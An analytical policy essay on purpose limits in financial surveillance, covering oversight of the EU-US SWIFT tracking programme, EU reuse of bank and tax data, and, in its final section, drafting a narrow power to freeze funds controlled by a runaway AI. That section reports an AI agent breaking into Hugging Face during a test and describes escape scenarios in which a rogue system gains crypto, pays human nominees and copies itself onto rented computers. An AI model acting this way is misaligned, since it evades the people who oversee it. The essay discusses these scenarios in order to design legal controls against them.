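Treasury stores the messages on a system with no connection to any other database, and nobody may copy them except for backup. By contrast, several US agencies download Bank Secrecy Act reports in bulk and combine them with other data. Isolation makes oversight practical, because overseers who watch this one system see every search of the messages.

Before each search, an analyst must enter the evidence that links the subject to terrorism or its financing, and the software won't run the search if nothing is entered. Because that evidence has to exist before the search, an analyst can't look through the messages for people whose payments seem odd and then call them suspects. The agreement bans data mining and automated profiling for the same reason. Another control stops any search that might return more than 10,000 leads, which can happen if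 someone types "or" instead of "and".

Software can check that the evidence field is filled in, but overseers have to judge whether the evidence is any good. SWIFT hires several overseers and the Commission appoints at least one. All of them hold American security clearances and work from a secure office that Treasury provides. They can see who is searching, for what and why. They can also ask for more evidence and block a search while they wait for the answer. They checked most searches as they happened and the rest within one working day. Treasury says it shares no results until the overseers have finished their review.

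From December 2018 to November 2021, analysts made 29,807 searches, or about 828 a month, down from 1,115 a month in the three years before. The pandemic explains part of the fall. The overseers asked questions about 697 searches, mostly as routine audits, and stopped or blocked 114, fewer than four in every thousand searches.

The low figure could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient, but the reasons for the 114 suggest that the overseers were paying attention. Some of the searches misspelled a suspect's name or swapped two digits of an account number, mistakes that only a careful reader would catch. More importantly, about half failed because the subject was too far removed from terrorism. A purpose limit is supposed to prevent this kind of drift, which happened roughly 56 times in three years among analysts who knew that someone was watching. The main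 text of the Commission's report mentions only search terms that were too broad, while the weak connection to terrorism appears in Treasury's written answers at the back.

The overseers stopped 22 of the searches while the analysts were making them and caught the other 92 in the logs, after the analysts had run them. Treasury says nobody used or passed on the results until the overseers were satisfied. This protects people from most of the harm, though somebody may already have looked at their payments.

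European police have to pass the same test when they ask Treasury to run a search for them. Of the 508 requests they made through Europol in the period, 44 (about one in eleven) did not include enough evidence of a link to terrorism for Treasury to process them. This rate is not directly comparable with the American one, because Treasury's analysts are trained on the system and many European officers use it only occasionally. It does show that the overseers applied the limit to European requests as well as American ones.

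### The reviewers and the leads

The agreement also requires joint reviews by the EU and the United States. The first took place in February 2011 and the sixth in March 2022. In the sixth, the Commission said it was "overall satisfied" with how the controls worked.

The conditions of the sixth review limit how far that verdict can be relied on. The EU team had two Commission officials and two data protection experts, all of whom signed non-disclosure agreements. Treasury checked the report for classified material before publication. The team talked to the overseers but, unlike earlier teams, did not visit their office or watch a demonstration of a search. It had access to the logs of all the searches, picked 20 at random to examine, and found no breach in them. Treasury withheld some details of the sampled searches because investigations were still open.

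Twenty searches are too few to find a rare problem. If one search in ten had been improper, a random sample of 20 would have included no improper searches about 12% of the time. The overseers' daily work is much better evidence because they check every search, but the public knows about it only through figures that Treasury compiled.

The programme's supporters usually cite the number of leads. Paulic's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* reports more than 58,000 for 2019 to 2021. EU Reporter's *EU-US co-operation on tackling terrorist financing continues to produce results* gives over 70,000 for 2016 to 2018, some of which helped investigations into the attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku. These numbers are less impressive than they sound, because each lead summarises one payment, and a single report to Europol contained 507 leads. Continued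 requests from European authorities are better evidence that the data is useful. These requests rose from about 2.5 a month in the agreement's first six months to about 14 a month by the sixth review.

The purpose limit also applies to leads after they are shared, when it is harder to enforce. Anyone who receives a lead may use it only to investigate terrorism and may not present it in a criminal trial, so an investigator has to obtain the evidence again by other means. Treasury must approve any further sharing in writing, but it told the reviewers that it "does not and could not track" where investigators had used leads to gather evidence for court. A police force that used a terrorism lead to open a tax case would be breaking the rules, but the overseers in Washington would have no way to detect it.

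### Five years, and sometimes longer

Treasury must delete messages within five years of receiving them if no analyst has extracted them in a search. Software has done this automatically since January 2018, and auditors hired by SWIFT check that it works.

They have reported one failure. In September 2020 Treasury found that it still had a batch of raw messages from March and April 2015, which it should have deleted several months earlier. Staff had saved the batch by accident while moving data between storage systems, with an auditor watching. Analysts could not search it, and Treasury reported the mistake itself and deleted the batch a week later. The failure is reassuring on balance because Treasury disclosed it, even though the auditors missed it at the time.

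The rule for extracted messages is a bigger weakness because it sets no fixed deadline for deletion. Treasury may keep them for as long as an investigation or prosecution needs them. A message counts as extracted once an analyst has opened it, and analysts close most of the messages they open within seconds, after seeing that they are irrelevant. Treasury can therefore keep an innocent person's payment record beyond the five-year limit. The reviewers in 2022 received no assurance that Treasury ever deletes such messages, and Treasury had identified no extracted messages for deletion during the review period. It was working on a way to return unused messages to the main pool, where the five-year limit would apply again.

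European data protection authorities also object to the five-year retention period. In December 2020 Andrea Jelinek, then chair of the European Data Protection Board, called it "very problematic", criticised the scale of the transfers and asked for a review of the whole agreement, as Propp recounted in Lawfare. Treasury answers that it still finds valuable leads in the older data. Both can be right, because any very large store of old payments will contain something useful to an investigator.

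The agreement gives people a right to ask, through their national data protection authority, whether Treasury has respected their rights. Almost nobody asks, probably because people never hear of the searches. Treasury received no such requests in the three years to November 2021. Its only appeal came from someone who wanted to be told more than that their rights had been respected, and Treasury refused it in 2017.

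Secrecy has kept out official watchdogs too. In 2014 Emily O'Reilly, the EU's Ombudsman, tried to inspect a report on Europol's part in the programme, written by another European body, the Joint Supervisory Body. A member of the European Parliament had complained that Europol would not release it. The United States refused permission, and O'Reilly had to close the case without seeing the report.

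### The NSA and the other way in

In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster Globo and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had targeted SWIFT and was collecting payment data for itself. If so, American intelligence could read some of the same messages without an overseer present, a written link to terrorism or a deadline for deleting them.

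That October the European Parliament voted 280 to 254 to call for the agreement's suspension. In the Greens/EFA statement *NSA/SWIFT scandal*, Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green member, said the revelations "make a mockery" of the agreement. Parliament could veto a new agreement, but only the Commission and the member governments could suspend an existing one. The Commission held formal consultations with the US government, accepted its written assurances in November and left the agreement in place.

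In 2022 the European Commission said Treasury had confirmed that the whole US government, "including all departments and agencies", had collected no messages from SWIFT in the EU except under the agreement. But Treasury's written answer, printed in the same document, makes that statement only about the Treasury Department, so it does not cover the NSA. Officials may have given the broader assurance in person or in 2013.

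Even the broader version covers only data taken from SWIFT in Europe. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published what appeared to be stolen NSA files. The files suggested that the agency had broken into EastNets, a Dubai company that connects banks in the Middle East to SWIFT. EastNets denied the break-in. If the files were genuine, the NSA could have read many SWIFT messages without taking them from SWIFT.

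None of this shows that anyone misused the TFTP. The agreement governs the messages that SWIFT gives to Treasury, so another agency that gets its own copies elsewhere may not be breaking it. But Europeans had wanted assurance that American agencies would read their payment data only to fight terrorism, and a limit on one department's database could not ensure that.

### Why the limit held inside the programme

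Within the programme, the terrorism-only limit has held well on the published record, at least up to the end of 2021. No leak, lawsuit or audit has shown Treasury using SWIFT data for tax collection, immigration enforcement or ordinary criminal investigations. The Bank Secrecy Act has never had such a strict limit. Most of the evidence that the SWIFT limit has held comes from Treasury, SWIFT, Europol and the Commission, all of which want the programme to continue.

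The safeguards were probably written mainly because Europe controlled the supply of data. Treasury needs a new batch of messages every month. Either side can suspend the agreement immediately if the other breaches it, or end it with six months' notice, and the veto of February 2010 had shown that Europe was willing to withhold the data. Breaking a promise to Congress or the American public would have carried no comparable penalty.

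The threat of suspension has limited force. A member of the American privacy board that reviewed the programme wrote in *How the US and Europe quietly share data to prevent terrorist attacks* (The Hill) that much of its SWIFT data comes from American sources, which the EU cannot cut off. European police also rely on the programme's leads, so suspension would hurt them too. The events of 2013 suggest that European governments would act only after a very clear breach.

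SWIFT had its own reasons to be strict about the limit. Its customers are banks all over the world, some in countries on bad terms with the United States, and they would look for another network if they thought the US government was reading their messages for commercial or political advantage. SWIFT also had enough bargaining power to have its own representatives present when the data was searched, whereas a bank that files a report with the US government has no say in what happens to it afterwards.

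The logs made those overseers effective by showing the reason for each search next to the name. Overseers can then question whether the reason is good enough, which they could hardly do with the name alone. Analysts also have to give the reason before they see the results, which makes it hard to invent a better one later.

Treasury probably has a good record partly because it had little need to break the limit. American investigators looking into fraud or tax evasion can use subpoenas, bank reports and requests to foreign police, and the NSA may have had its own source of payment messages. Officials find it easier to obey a limit when they can get what they want elsewhere. But that doesn't explain the 56 or so searches that someone wanted to make and the overseers stopped because they went too far from terrorism.

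### Oversight since 2021

The next joint review was due at the beginning of 2024, but the European Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The public therefore has no figures on searches or blocked searches for the past five years. *ProtectEU* (February 2026), a Commission counter-terrorism plan, described the agreement as still in use and a source of valuable leads but did not discuss its safeguards.

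The programme has also lost an American watchdog. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, concluded in November 2020, after a three-year review, that the TFTP was thoughtfully designed and appropriately protected privacy, though it recommended clearer written guidance for analysts and a bigger role for privacy experts. In January 2025 the Trump administration asked the board's three Democratic members to resign, according to Defense One's *Trump ejects Democrats from intelligence-and-privacy oversight board* (2025). The administration dismissed them when they did not, leaving Beth Williams as the only member.

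In April 2026 the board's staff still produced a report, largely favourable, on a different surveillance power, and civil liberties groups questioned whether a report from a one-member board was valid, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in the trial court. The government appealed, and Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting the two. The Supreme Court has since ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can fire members of many independent agencies without cause. TACD, a transatlantic consumer coalition, puts the number at more than 20 agencies in *EU and U.S. consumer groups question the ability of the FTC*. Members of boards like this one now have reason to fear dismissal for an unwelcome finding.

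In *Consequences of the Trump administration for data protection and privacy*, the European politician García Hermida-Van Der Walle (2025) asked the Commission in February 2025 whether personal data sent to the United States for law enforcement was still adequately protected. She also asked about the separate framework for commercial data. The Commission replied in April that it had no plans to suspend that framework. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) found the answer evasive.

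Losing the board does limited damage to the TFTP, because none of the daily controls relied on it. SWIFT and the Commission choose the overseers, whom an American president can't fire. He could withdraw the security clearances they need, but the EU would notice at once and could stop approving requests for data.

A bigger risk is that the meaning of terrorism changes while the controls stay the same. The 2019–2020 review recommended adding three jurisdictions to the monthly requests to address racially or ethnically motivated violent extremists, which was a fair response to real attacks. Since early 2025, the United States has labeled drug cartels, European anarchist groups and an Italian email provider as terrorists. The agreement has its own definition of terrorism, so an American label does not settle whether a search is allowed. But that definition is about as broad as the one in President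 Bush's 2001 freezing order, and it also covers people who give financial or technical support. An analyst could make a respectable case for searching the payments of a violent cartel, and then those of the companies that pay it for protection.

An overseer would have to decide how far down that chain the link to terrorism still counts. Overseers rejected about 56 searches over the link to terrorism when most of the targets were presumably jihadists and their supporters. Nobody outside the programme knows whether Treasury has asked to search for cartels, or how overseers have handled any such requests.

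Europe may soon widen the purpose on its own. In a February 2026 plan, the Commission revived the idea of a European tracking system, which it wants in place by 2030. The system would cover crypto-assets and transfers within the EU, including the SEPA payments that the Americans may not request. Parliament wanted such a system in 2010 so that less data would leave Europe and only terrorism would justify a search. The new version is meant to track "organised crime proceeds" as well as terrorist financing.

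## European limits on reuse of bank and tax data

The SWIFT agreement allows the US Treasury to use the data it receives only to fight terrorism, but European authorities follow a looser rule when they use Europeans' financial data themselves. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a new use must be compatible with the original purpose but need not match it. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) describe this framework as allowing changes of purpose under narrow conditions rather than banning them outright.

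### When a new purpose is compatible

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for judging whether a new use of personal data is compatible with the original purpose. They include the link between the two purposes, the relationship between the person and the collector, the sensitivity of the data, how the new use could affect the person, and whether there are safeguards such as encryption. A bank could probably use its payment records to spot fraud on customers' accounts, because customers would expect that. Selling the same records to a health insurer would almost certainly fail the test.

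The compatibility test does not apply if the person consents or if an EU or national law authorises the new use. That law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, including security, crime-fighting and taxation. A legislature can therefore permit a use that would fail the test, though a court can still review whether the law meets those conditions.

Building firms in Sweden must record who is on site so that tax inspectors can catch undeclared work. A client who disputed a builder's bill wanted to use the record to check the hours worked. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a Swedish court could order the firm to produce the record under national law, but only after weighing the workers' privacy.

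A separate 2016 directive sets an easier test for police. They may reuse data from one criminal case in another if the law authorises it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate.

Anti-money-laundering law applies the general rule to banks, which collect passports and explanations of wealth from customers who can hardly refuse. The 2024 regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) bans commercial use of this data and any further processing incompatible with preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. A bank that asks where a large deposit came from cannot use the answer to sell the customer investments. The 2015 directive, which the new rules replace in July 2027, banned all other uses and gave commercial use only as an example, so the new wording leaves more room for argument about noncommercial uses. Both laws bind banks but do little to restrain the governments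 that receive the data.

### The bank-account registers

In May 2018 the EU required every member state to set up a central register of bank accounts, or a system for searching all banks' account records at once. Without one, investigators looking for a suspect's account may have to write to every bank in the country. The registers show each account's number, holder, and opening and closing dates, who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer, and who rents a safe-deposit box. They do not show balances or payments.

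The registers were meant for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. Each country's financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, got direct access. Other authorities could use the data only against those two crimes and the crimes that produce the laundered money.

The European Commission had plans to widen that purpose before the registers existed. In February 2016 it committed to explore opening them to criminal investigators, tax authorities and anti-corruption agencies. It formally proposed the wider access on April 17, 2018, six weeks before the law requiring the registers was signed.

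The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1153* (2019) lets designated authorities search their national bank account register directly when investigating serious crime. It defines serious crime as any of about 30 offences that Europol handles, including car crime, forgery and environmental crime. According to its preamble, member states may also give investigators of less serious crimes access to the data.

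Only authorised staff may search the register, and only case by case. Its operator must log each search with a case file number and the officer's identity, and a data protection officer checks the logs regularly. These records are better than those many American agencies keep of their use of bank reports. But unlike the rules for analysts searching SWIFT data, the directive does not require the officer to write down a reason, and it gives no outsider the power to stop a search.

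The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority, had commented on the proposal. The Commission must consult the EDPS on any bill that affects personal data, according to an EDPS press release (2021), but lawmakers can ignore its advice. The EDPS (2018) noted that the Commission's own internal reviewers were worried about sharing data on a wider range of crimes and about the lack of a judge's approval.

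Lawmakers took much of the EDPS's advice on procedure. They required staff training and kept search results out of the logs, which would otherwise have become a second store of personal data. The proposal would have required member states to restrict people's right to see the data held on them, but the final text only allows such restrictions, within the limits of general privacy law.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had less effect with its advice about purpose. It suggested dropping tax authorities from the directive unless someone could explain their role, because Europol's list of crimes did not include tax crimes. The directive still lets member states designate tax authorities that investigate crimes. The EDPS also wanted the binding articles to exclude administrative inquiries, such as routine tax audits. Lawmakers left that exclusion in the preamble, which guides how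 judges interpret the directive but creates no duty of its own.

The European Parliament and Council's *Amending Directive (EU) 2019/1153 as regards access by competent authorities* (2024) widened access again and will let investigators search other member states' registers through a shared system called BARIS. Parliament approved it by 571 votes to 18, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. In the same month Parliament passed a new anti-money-laundering directive that gives direct access to BARIS only to financial intelligence units, so reading that directive alone would give the wrong idea of who can search the system.

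Brussels Signal's *New EU bank account powers worry privacy advocates* (2023) reports that the Commission called the effect on privacy "limited" because police would get no data they could not already obtain. But a detective who has to ask another country for help will do so only when the case seems worth the effort, and BARIS removes most of that effort. The 2024 anti-money-laundering directive also adds securities and crypto-asset accounts to the registers, and the police directive uses that directive's list to define what officers may search. Police could therefore gain access to anything later added to the list without a separate vote on police access, much as new racketeering offences extend the American law on laundering.

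The 2024 text lets investigators process what they find through BARIS "only for the purpose for which it was collected", but it leaves in place the rule that lets police reuse data in other criminal cases. An officer who finds an account in a drug case may still be able to use that information in a fraud case, though the limit should make it harder to pass the information to an office that checks benefit claims. Nobody can yet say how well the limit works, because member states have until July 2029 to open cross-border access.

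### Tax data and the speciality rule

Under a rule called speciality, a country that receives information about a taxpayer from another country may use it only for the purposes for which it was sent. The idea comes from extradition, where a country that receives a suspect may normally try that person only for the offences named in the request. In 2019 Switzerland's highest court let officials give France data on about 40,000 UBS accounts, after accepting French assurances that the data would not be used in the criminal case against the bank.

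Most tax treaties follow a model published by the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. Article 26 of the model limits the use of exchanged information to assessing and collecting taxes, enforcing tax law, and related appeals and oversight. Since 2012 it has also allowed other uses if the laws of both countries permit them and the sending country's tax authority agrees. For example, if Germany sends France account details for a tax audit and French police want them for a corruption case, Germany's tax authority must agree and both countries' laws must allow that kind of use. The multilateral convention on tax assistance, which covers more than 140 jurisdictions, also requires that the sender agree to other uses and that the sender's own law allow them.

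Requiring the sending government's consent to reuse protects that government better than it protects the taxpayer, who has no part in the decision and might oppose a use that the government accepts.

The EU has gradually reduced the need for permission to reuse tax information that member countries exchange. Its 2011 directive on administrative cooperation in tax required the sending country's permission for most uses outside tax, but the sender had to give it if its own authorities could use the information for similar purposes. A 2021 amendment let each country circulate a list of uses that it approved in advance. In October 2023, the member governments adopted another amendment, DAC8. It makes crypto-asset companies report their customers' transactions to tax authorities, which pass the data to the customers' home countries. It also lets the receiving country use exchanged tax information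 without asking permission for customs duties, for action against money laundering and terrorist financing, and for enforcing EU sanctions, which include asset freezes.

The sending country can therefore no longer veto some of the most important new uses case by case. It agreed to this in advance, because EU tax laws need the support of every member government, but a government voting once on a general rule cannot examine the facts of each later case. DAC8 has applied since January 2026. The first exchanges of crypto data are due in 2027, and most of the people in the data will not be under suspicion.

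In December 2016 the EU also required member states to give tax authorities access to information collected under anti-money-laundering rules, including company-ownership data. Launderers often evade tax, so there is a reasonable case for sharing data in each direction, but together the changes leave little of the old separation between tax files and anti-money-laundering files. American tax-secrecy law also relies on a list of permitted uses, and in both systems lawmakers can add to the list whenever they choose.

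### The court and the company-ownership registers

The main judicial check came in a dispute over registers of company owners. EU countries keep registers of "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control a company, even if someone else's name is on the paperwork. Under the 2015 anti-money-laundering directive, authorities, banks checking their customers and anyone with a "legitimate interest" could consult them. In July 2016, after the Panama Papers leak exposed the owners of thousands of offshore companies, the Commission proposed opening the registers to everyone. It explicitly said that it was also targeting tax evasion.

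The *Summary of the Opinion of the European Data Protection Supervisor* (EDPS, 2017) objected that the proposal added purposes without clearly identifying them, and that measures acceptable against terrorism might be excessive against tax evasion. The Commission had not consulted the EDPS before publishing the proposal. By the time of the opinion, the member governments had removed the references to tax evasion from their draft. But the EDPS noticed that they had kept modified versions of the tools designed to fight it, so the deletion did not achieve much.

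The governments had thought public access disproportionate and preferred to keep the legitimate-interest test, according to Agence Europe's *Publication of beneficial owners of shell companies re-tabled by European Parliament*. Parliament restored public access in the final directive of May 2018. The official justification was now the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing. Greater confidence in markets was only "a positive side effect", according to a passage of the preamble quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022).

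Two challenges reached the Court of Justice of the European Union from Luxembourg. A company called Sovim and a property company's owner, known in the case as WM, had asked the register to restrict access to their details, and it had refused. On November 22, 2022, the Court struck down the rule that gave everyone access. According to its press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), the judges accepted that preventing money laundering can justify even a serious intrusion on privacy, and that public access helps prevent it. But anyone could look up a person's finances, keep a copy and pass it on, and the judges did not think the extra benefit over the old legitimate-interest rule made up for this. The Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the judges did not consider this a good reason to give everyone access.

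Fighting money laundering and terrorist financing therefore remained a valid purpose, and authorities and banks kept their access. *Court of Justice of the European Union stops public access*, a note by the Austrian law firm Binder Grösswang, explains that the old legitimate-interest rule applied again. The EU's member governments had offered general transparency as a further justification, but the Court held that the EU's transparency principle concerns public institutions and cannot by itself justify publishing private people's data.

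A critic quoted in The Irish Times' *ECJ ruling on company ownership branded a 'setback' in fight against crime* (2022) complained that the Court had paid little attention to how reporters and campaigners use public registers of company ownership. The Court did accept that journalists and groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest, but Luxembourg and several other countries closed their registers to the public almost at once, and reporters had to wait for new rules. Luxembourg has since passed a law that gives access to professionals with anti-money-laundering duties and people with a proven interest, such as journalists and non-profits, according to A&O Shearman's *Luxembourg adapts its RCS and RBE legislations after CJEU ruling*.

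The 2024 anti-money-laundering directive lists people who count as having a legitimate interest, a term the Commission had found hard to define. They include journalists, academics and campaigners who work on money laundering, and people about to do business with a company who want to avoid any link to money laundering. A register normally has 12 working days to answer an application, and access then lasts three years. This meets most of the Court's objection and gives reporters a firmer right of access than they had under the 2015 rule.

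*Summary of the Opinion of the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2021) urged lawmakers to give tax authorities access to the ownership registers only for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. Lawmakers again did not follow the advice, and the 2024 directive gives direct access to both tax authorities and the bodies that enforce EU sanctions.

The Court applied the same reasoning to shareholders on September 3, 2026. Latvia published the names, identification numbers and contact addresses of everyone who owned shares in a public limited company, and let users download all of this data anonymously. Seventeen minority shareholders complained. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *EU law does not require the disclosure of information* (2026), Latvia's Constitutional Court had identified three purposes for publication, and the Court of Justice assessed each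 separately. Publishing small shareholders' details seemed to do nothing to protect people who deal with the company. Limiting access to people with a legitimate interest would be a less intrusive way to prevent money laundering. To enforce sanctions, Latvia could also publish only the details of shareholders on a sanctions list.

This approach makes it harder to defend a broad measure by citing several purposes. In the American case about small parcels, the President benefited from having two declared emergencies to cite. The judges in Luxembourg instead asked whether each of the three purposes required this much disclosure, so citing three was no better than citing one. The Latvian court still has to decide the case itself.

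### Whether open amendment counts as failure

The EU widened the original limit on the bank-account registers less than 13 months after setting it. Member states had until September 2020 to set up the registers, so lawmakers had agreed to a second purpose before many of the registers existed.

The European process is nevertheless close to the best that open amendment can achieve. The Commission published its plans, and an independent authority criticised them in public. Parliament and the member governments then voted, and the Court later struck down the part that went furthest. Nobody had to stretch the meaning of a word in an old law, as President Trump's lawyers did with "regulate". A voter who thinks police should be able to find a murder suspect's bank account can reasonably say the system worked.

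But the Court could intervene because the intrusion was visible. Company owners knew that anyone could look them up, and they could ask the register to stop it. People usually do not find out when a detective searches for their accounts, and the directive lets member states restrict their right to ask. Court review offers little protection when nobody can see a use well enough to challenge it. The Court does not appear to have ruled on police access to the account registers.

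The EDPS's advice has also changed how officials search more than what they may search for. These changes are worthwhile because they make abuse easier to catch, but they do not confine a dataset to its original purpose. The Commission's 2016 plans would have been a better guide than the purpose clause for anyone deciding in 2018 whether to accept the account registers.

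## Writing a purpose limit for an AI emergency freeze power

No country appears to have a law that lets officials freeze money because an AI system controls it, and nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for one. Legislators and researchers have proposed emergency powers over AI, but these apply to computers, companies and users rather than money. Whoever drafts a freeze power can therefore include a purpose limit before any agency gets used to working without one.

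### Proposals for emergency powers over AI

*The Law of Stop* (2026) surveys legal duties to stop AI systems in countries including China, South Korea and Vietnam. Most of the targets it lists are the systems themselves or their availability on the market.

The main American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a similar focus. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a very large AI system after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

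The definition of loss of control requires no harm. Read literally, it covers a customer service system that has learned to end calls early. Yet the sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), presents the power as one over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. In 2001, a British minister similarly called a general economic freezing power "specific to terrorism".

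The bill limits the Secretary's power in some ways but not others. An order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must report it to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer in five days. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. But the order has no expiry date, and the list of things the Secretary may order is open-ended. The Secretary would update the definitions of the companies and systems covered every year, taking into account any factors "the Secretary determines relevant", so the power could reach new targets without a vote. Companies would also have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service", which would cover many people who have nothing to do with a runaway AI.

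The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends. The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have applied to that breach.

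In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres and AI systems. Under the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of using them, and the High Court could cancel the measures and order compensation. These safeguards are better than the American bill's. But if ministers suspected someone of disobeying the rules, they could also "take any other action necessary to control the risk", and a lawyer could argue that this includes freezing payments. The amendment also covers emergencies that an AI system causes by "non-autonomous means", which would include a human hacker using AI as a tool.

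Eleven MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported the amendment, but the government had not endorsed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were still asking for an AI kill switch in September. In October the government proposed its own clause. Smith (2026) complained in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, and that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it.

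Two papers come closer to addressing an AI system's access to money, though neither proposes a power to freeze. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests strong identity checks on online financial services to make it harder for a rogue system to build up resources. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes using China's emergency management system to deal with catastrophic AI risks, including an AI that escapes its makers and acquires resources by itself.

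Existing law could fill part of the gap. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) names the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and export controls among the most promising powers for overseeing advanced AI. IEEPA applies only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and an AI system has no nationality. The President might therefore be unable to use IEEPA to freeze a runaway system's money if an American nominee held it, but probably could if even one foreigner had a claim to it.

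### The export-control order of June 2026

The Commerce Department used an old export-control power as a kill switch before Congress had voted on one. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

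Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company turned the models off for everyone late that Friday, presumably because it could not sort its users by nationality overnight. As a result, a rule about exports cut off users inside the United States, including American citizens.

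The government did not publish the order, so outsiders could not compare it with its purpose. Anthropic described it as citing "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials.

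The officials may have had good reason to worry about what the models could do. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The episode supports writing a specific law in advance, since a frightened government without a suitable power will use an unsuitable one. But a narrow AI statute would not have stopped the Commerce Department from sending the same letter unless it also provided that export controls no longer applied.

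### Why a narrow power would come under pressure

An AI system has no passport to show a bank, so to keep money it needs a crypto wallet, which anyone with the key can use, a company that someone has registered, or a person willing to act as its nominee. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) calls access to crypto "virtually synonymous" with the ability to gain resources autonomously, because a system could use crypto to rent computers and install copies of itself on them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a scenario in which a runaway system copies the methods of North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and crypto theft.

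If the law covers only wallets that the AI system holds itself, the system can pay a person to hold one, and each such intermediary gives lawmakers a reason to widen the law. But a law that covers everyone who helps the system would have the same kind of wording that let American terrorist designations spread along chains of association. It would also cover some freelancers who had no idea that their client was software.

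Fraud puts a more ordinary pressure on the purpose limit. A criminal who runs a hundred AI agents through a hundred accounts could leave much the same trail as a runaway system, with new accounts, payments at all hours and quick conversion into crypto. Fraud has victims every day, but the emergency might never come, so the agency with the freeze power would sit idle for years while people who had lost their savings asked why it was not helping them. Most ministers would be reluctant to defend the limit to those people.

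Using the power also requires information. Screening everyone's accounts to find a hidden system's is a bad idea, though governments will be tempted to do it. Such accounts are so rare that even very accurate software would flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose, for illustration, that officials screen 100 million accounts, of which a rogue system controls 10. Their software wrongly flags only 0.01% of innocent accounts, or one in 10,000.

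Out of 100 million accounts, the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, or about 10,000 innocent accounts. Even if it catches all 10 guilty ones, only about one flagged account in a thousand is guilty. Twenty investigators spending half an hour on each would need more than six working weeks to check them all, and by then the money would be gone. Software a hundred times more accurate would still flag about 100 innocent accounts along with the 10 guilty ones.

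The accounts flagged by mistake would belong to people whose payments look odd, such as small traders who use payment bots, migrants who send money through several apps, tax evaders and petty fraudsters. The list would be nearly useless for finding a rogue system but quite valuable to a tax office or a fraud squad, and an agency that had paid for it would be reluctant to delete it.

Starting from the rogue system works much better, but someone first has to find a wallet it has used. If investigators then follow the payments from that wallet to 200 accounts, 10 of which the system controls, even a crude test that wrongly flags one innocent account in ten would produce only 19 false alarms.

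### A model clause

The clause below assumes that another part of the law defines the triggering event and names who certifies it. The certificate has to identify which copies of a system are outside human control, because millions of customers may be using the same model properly. "The Agency" is whichever body holds the power.

1. The Agency may freeze funds only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the certified system controls them. A system controls funds if it decides when and where they move, whether it holds the keys or a person or company carries out its instructions. A person's own funds do not become a target because that person dealt with the system, worked for it or took payment from it.
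2. The Agency may order whoever holds the funds to stop transfers out, preserve the records and state the balance. It may order nothing else under this Act.
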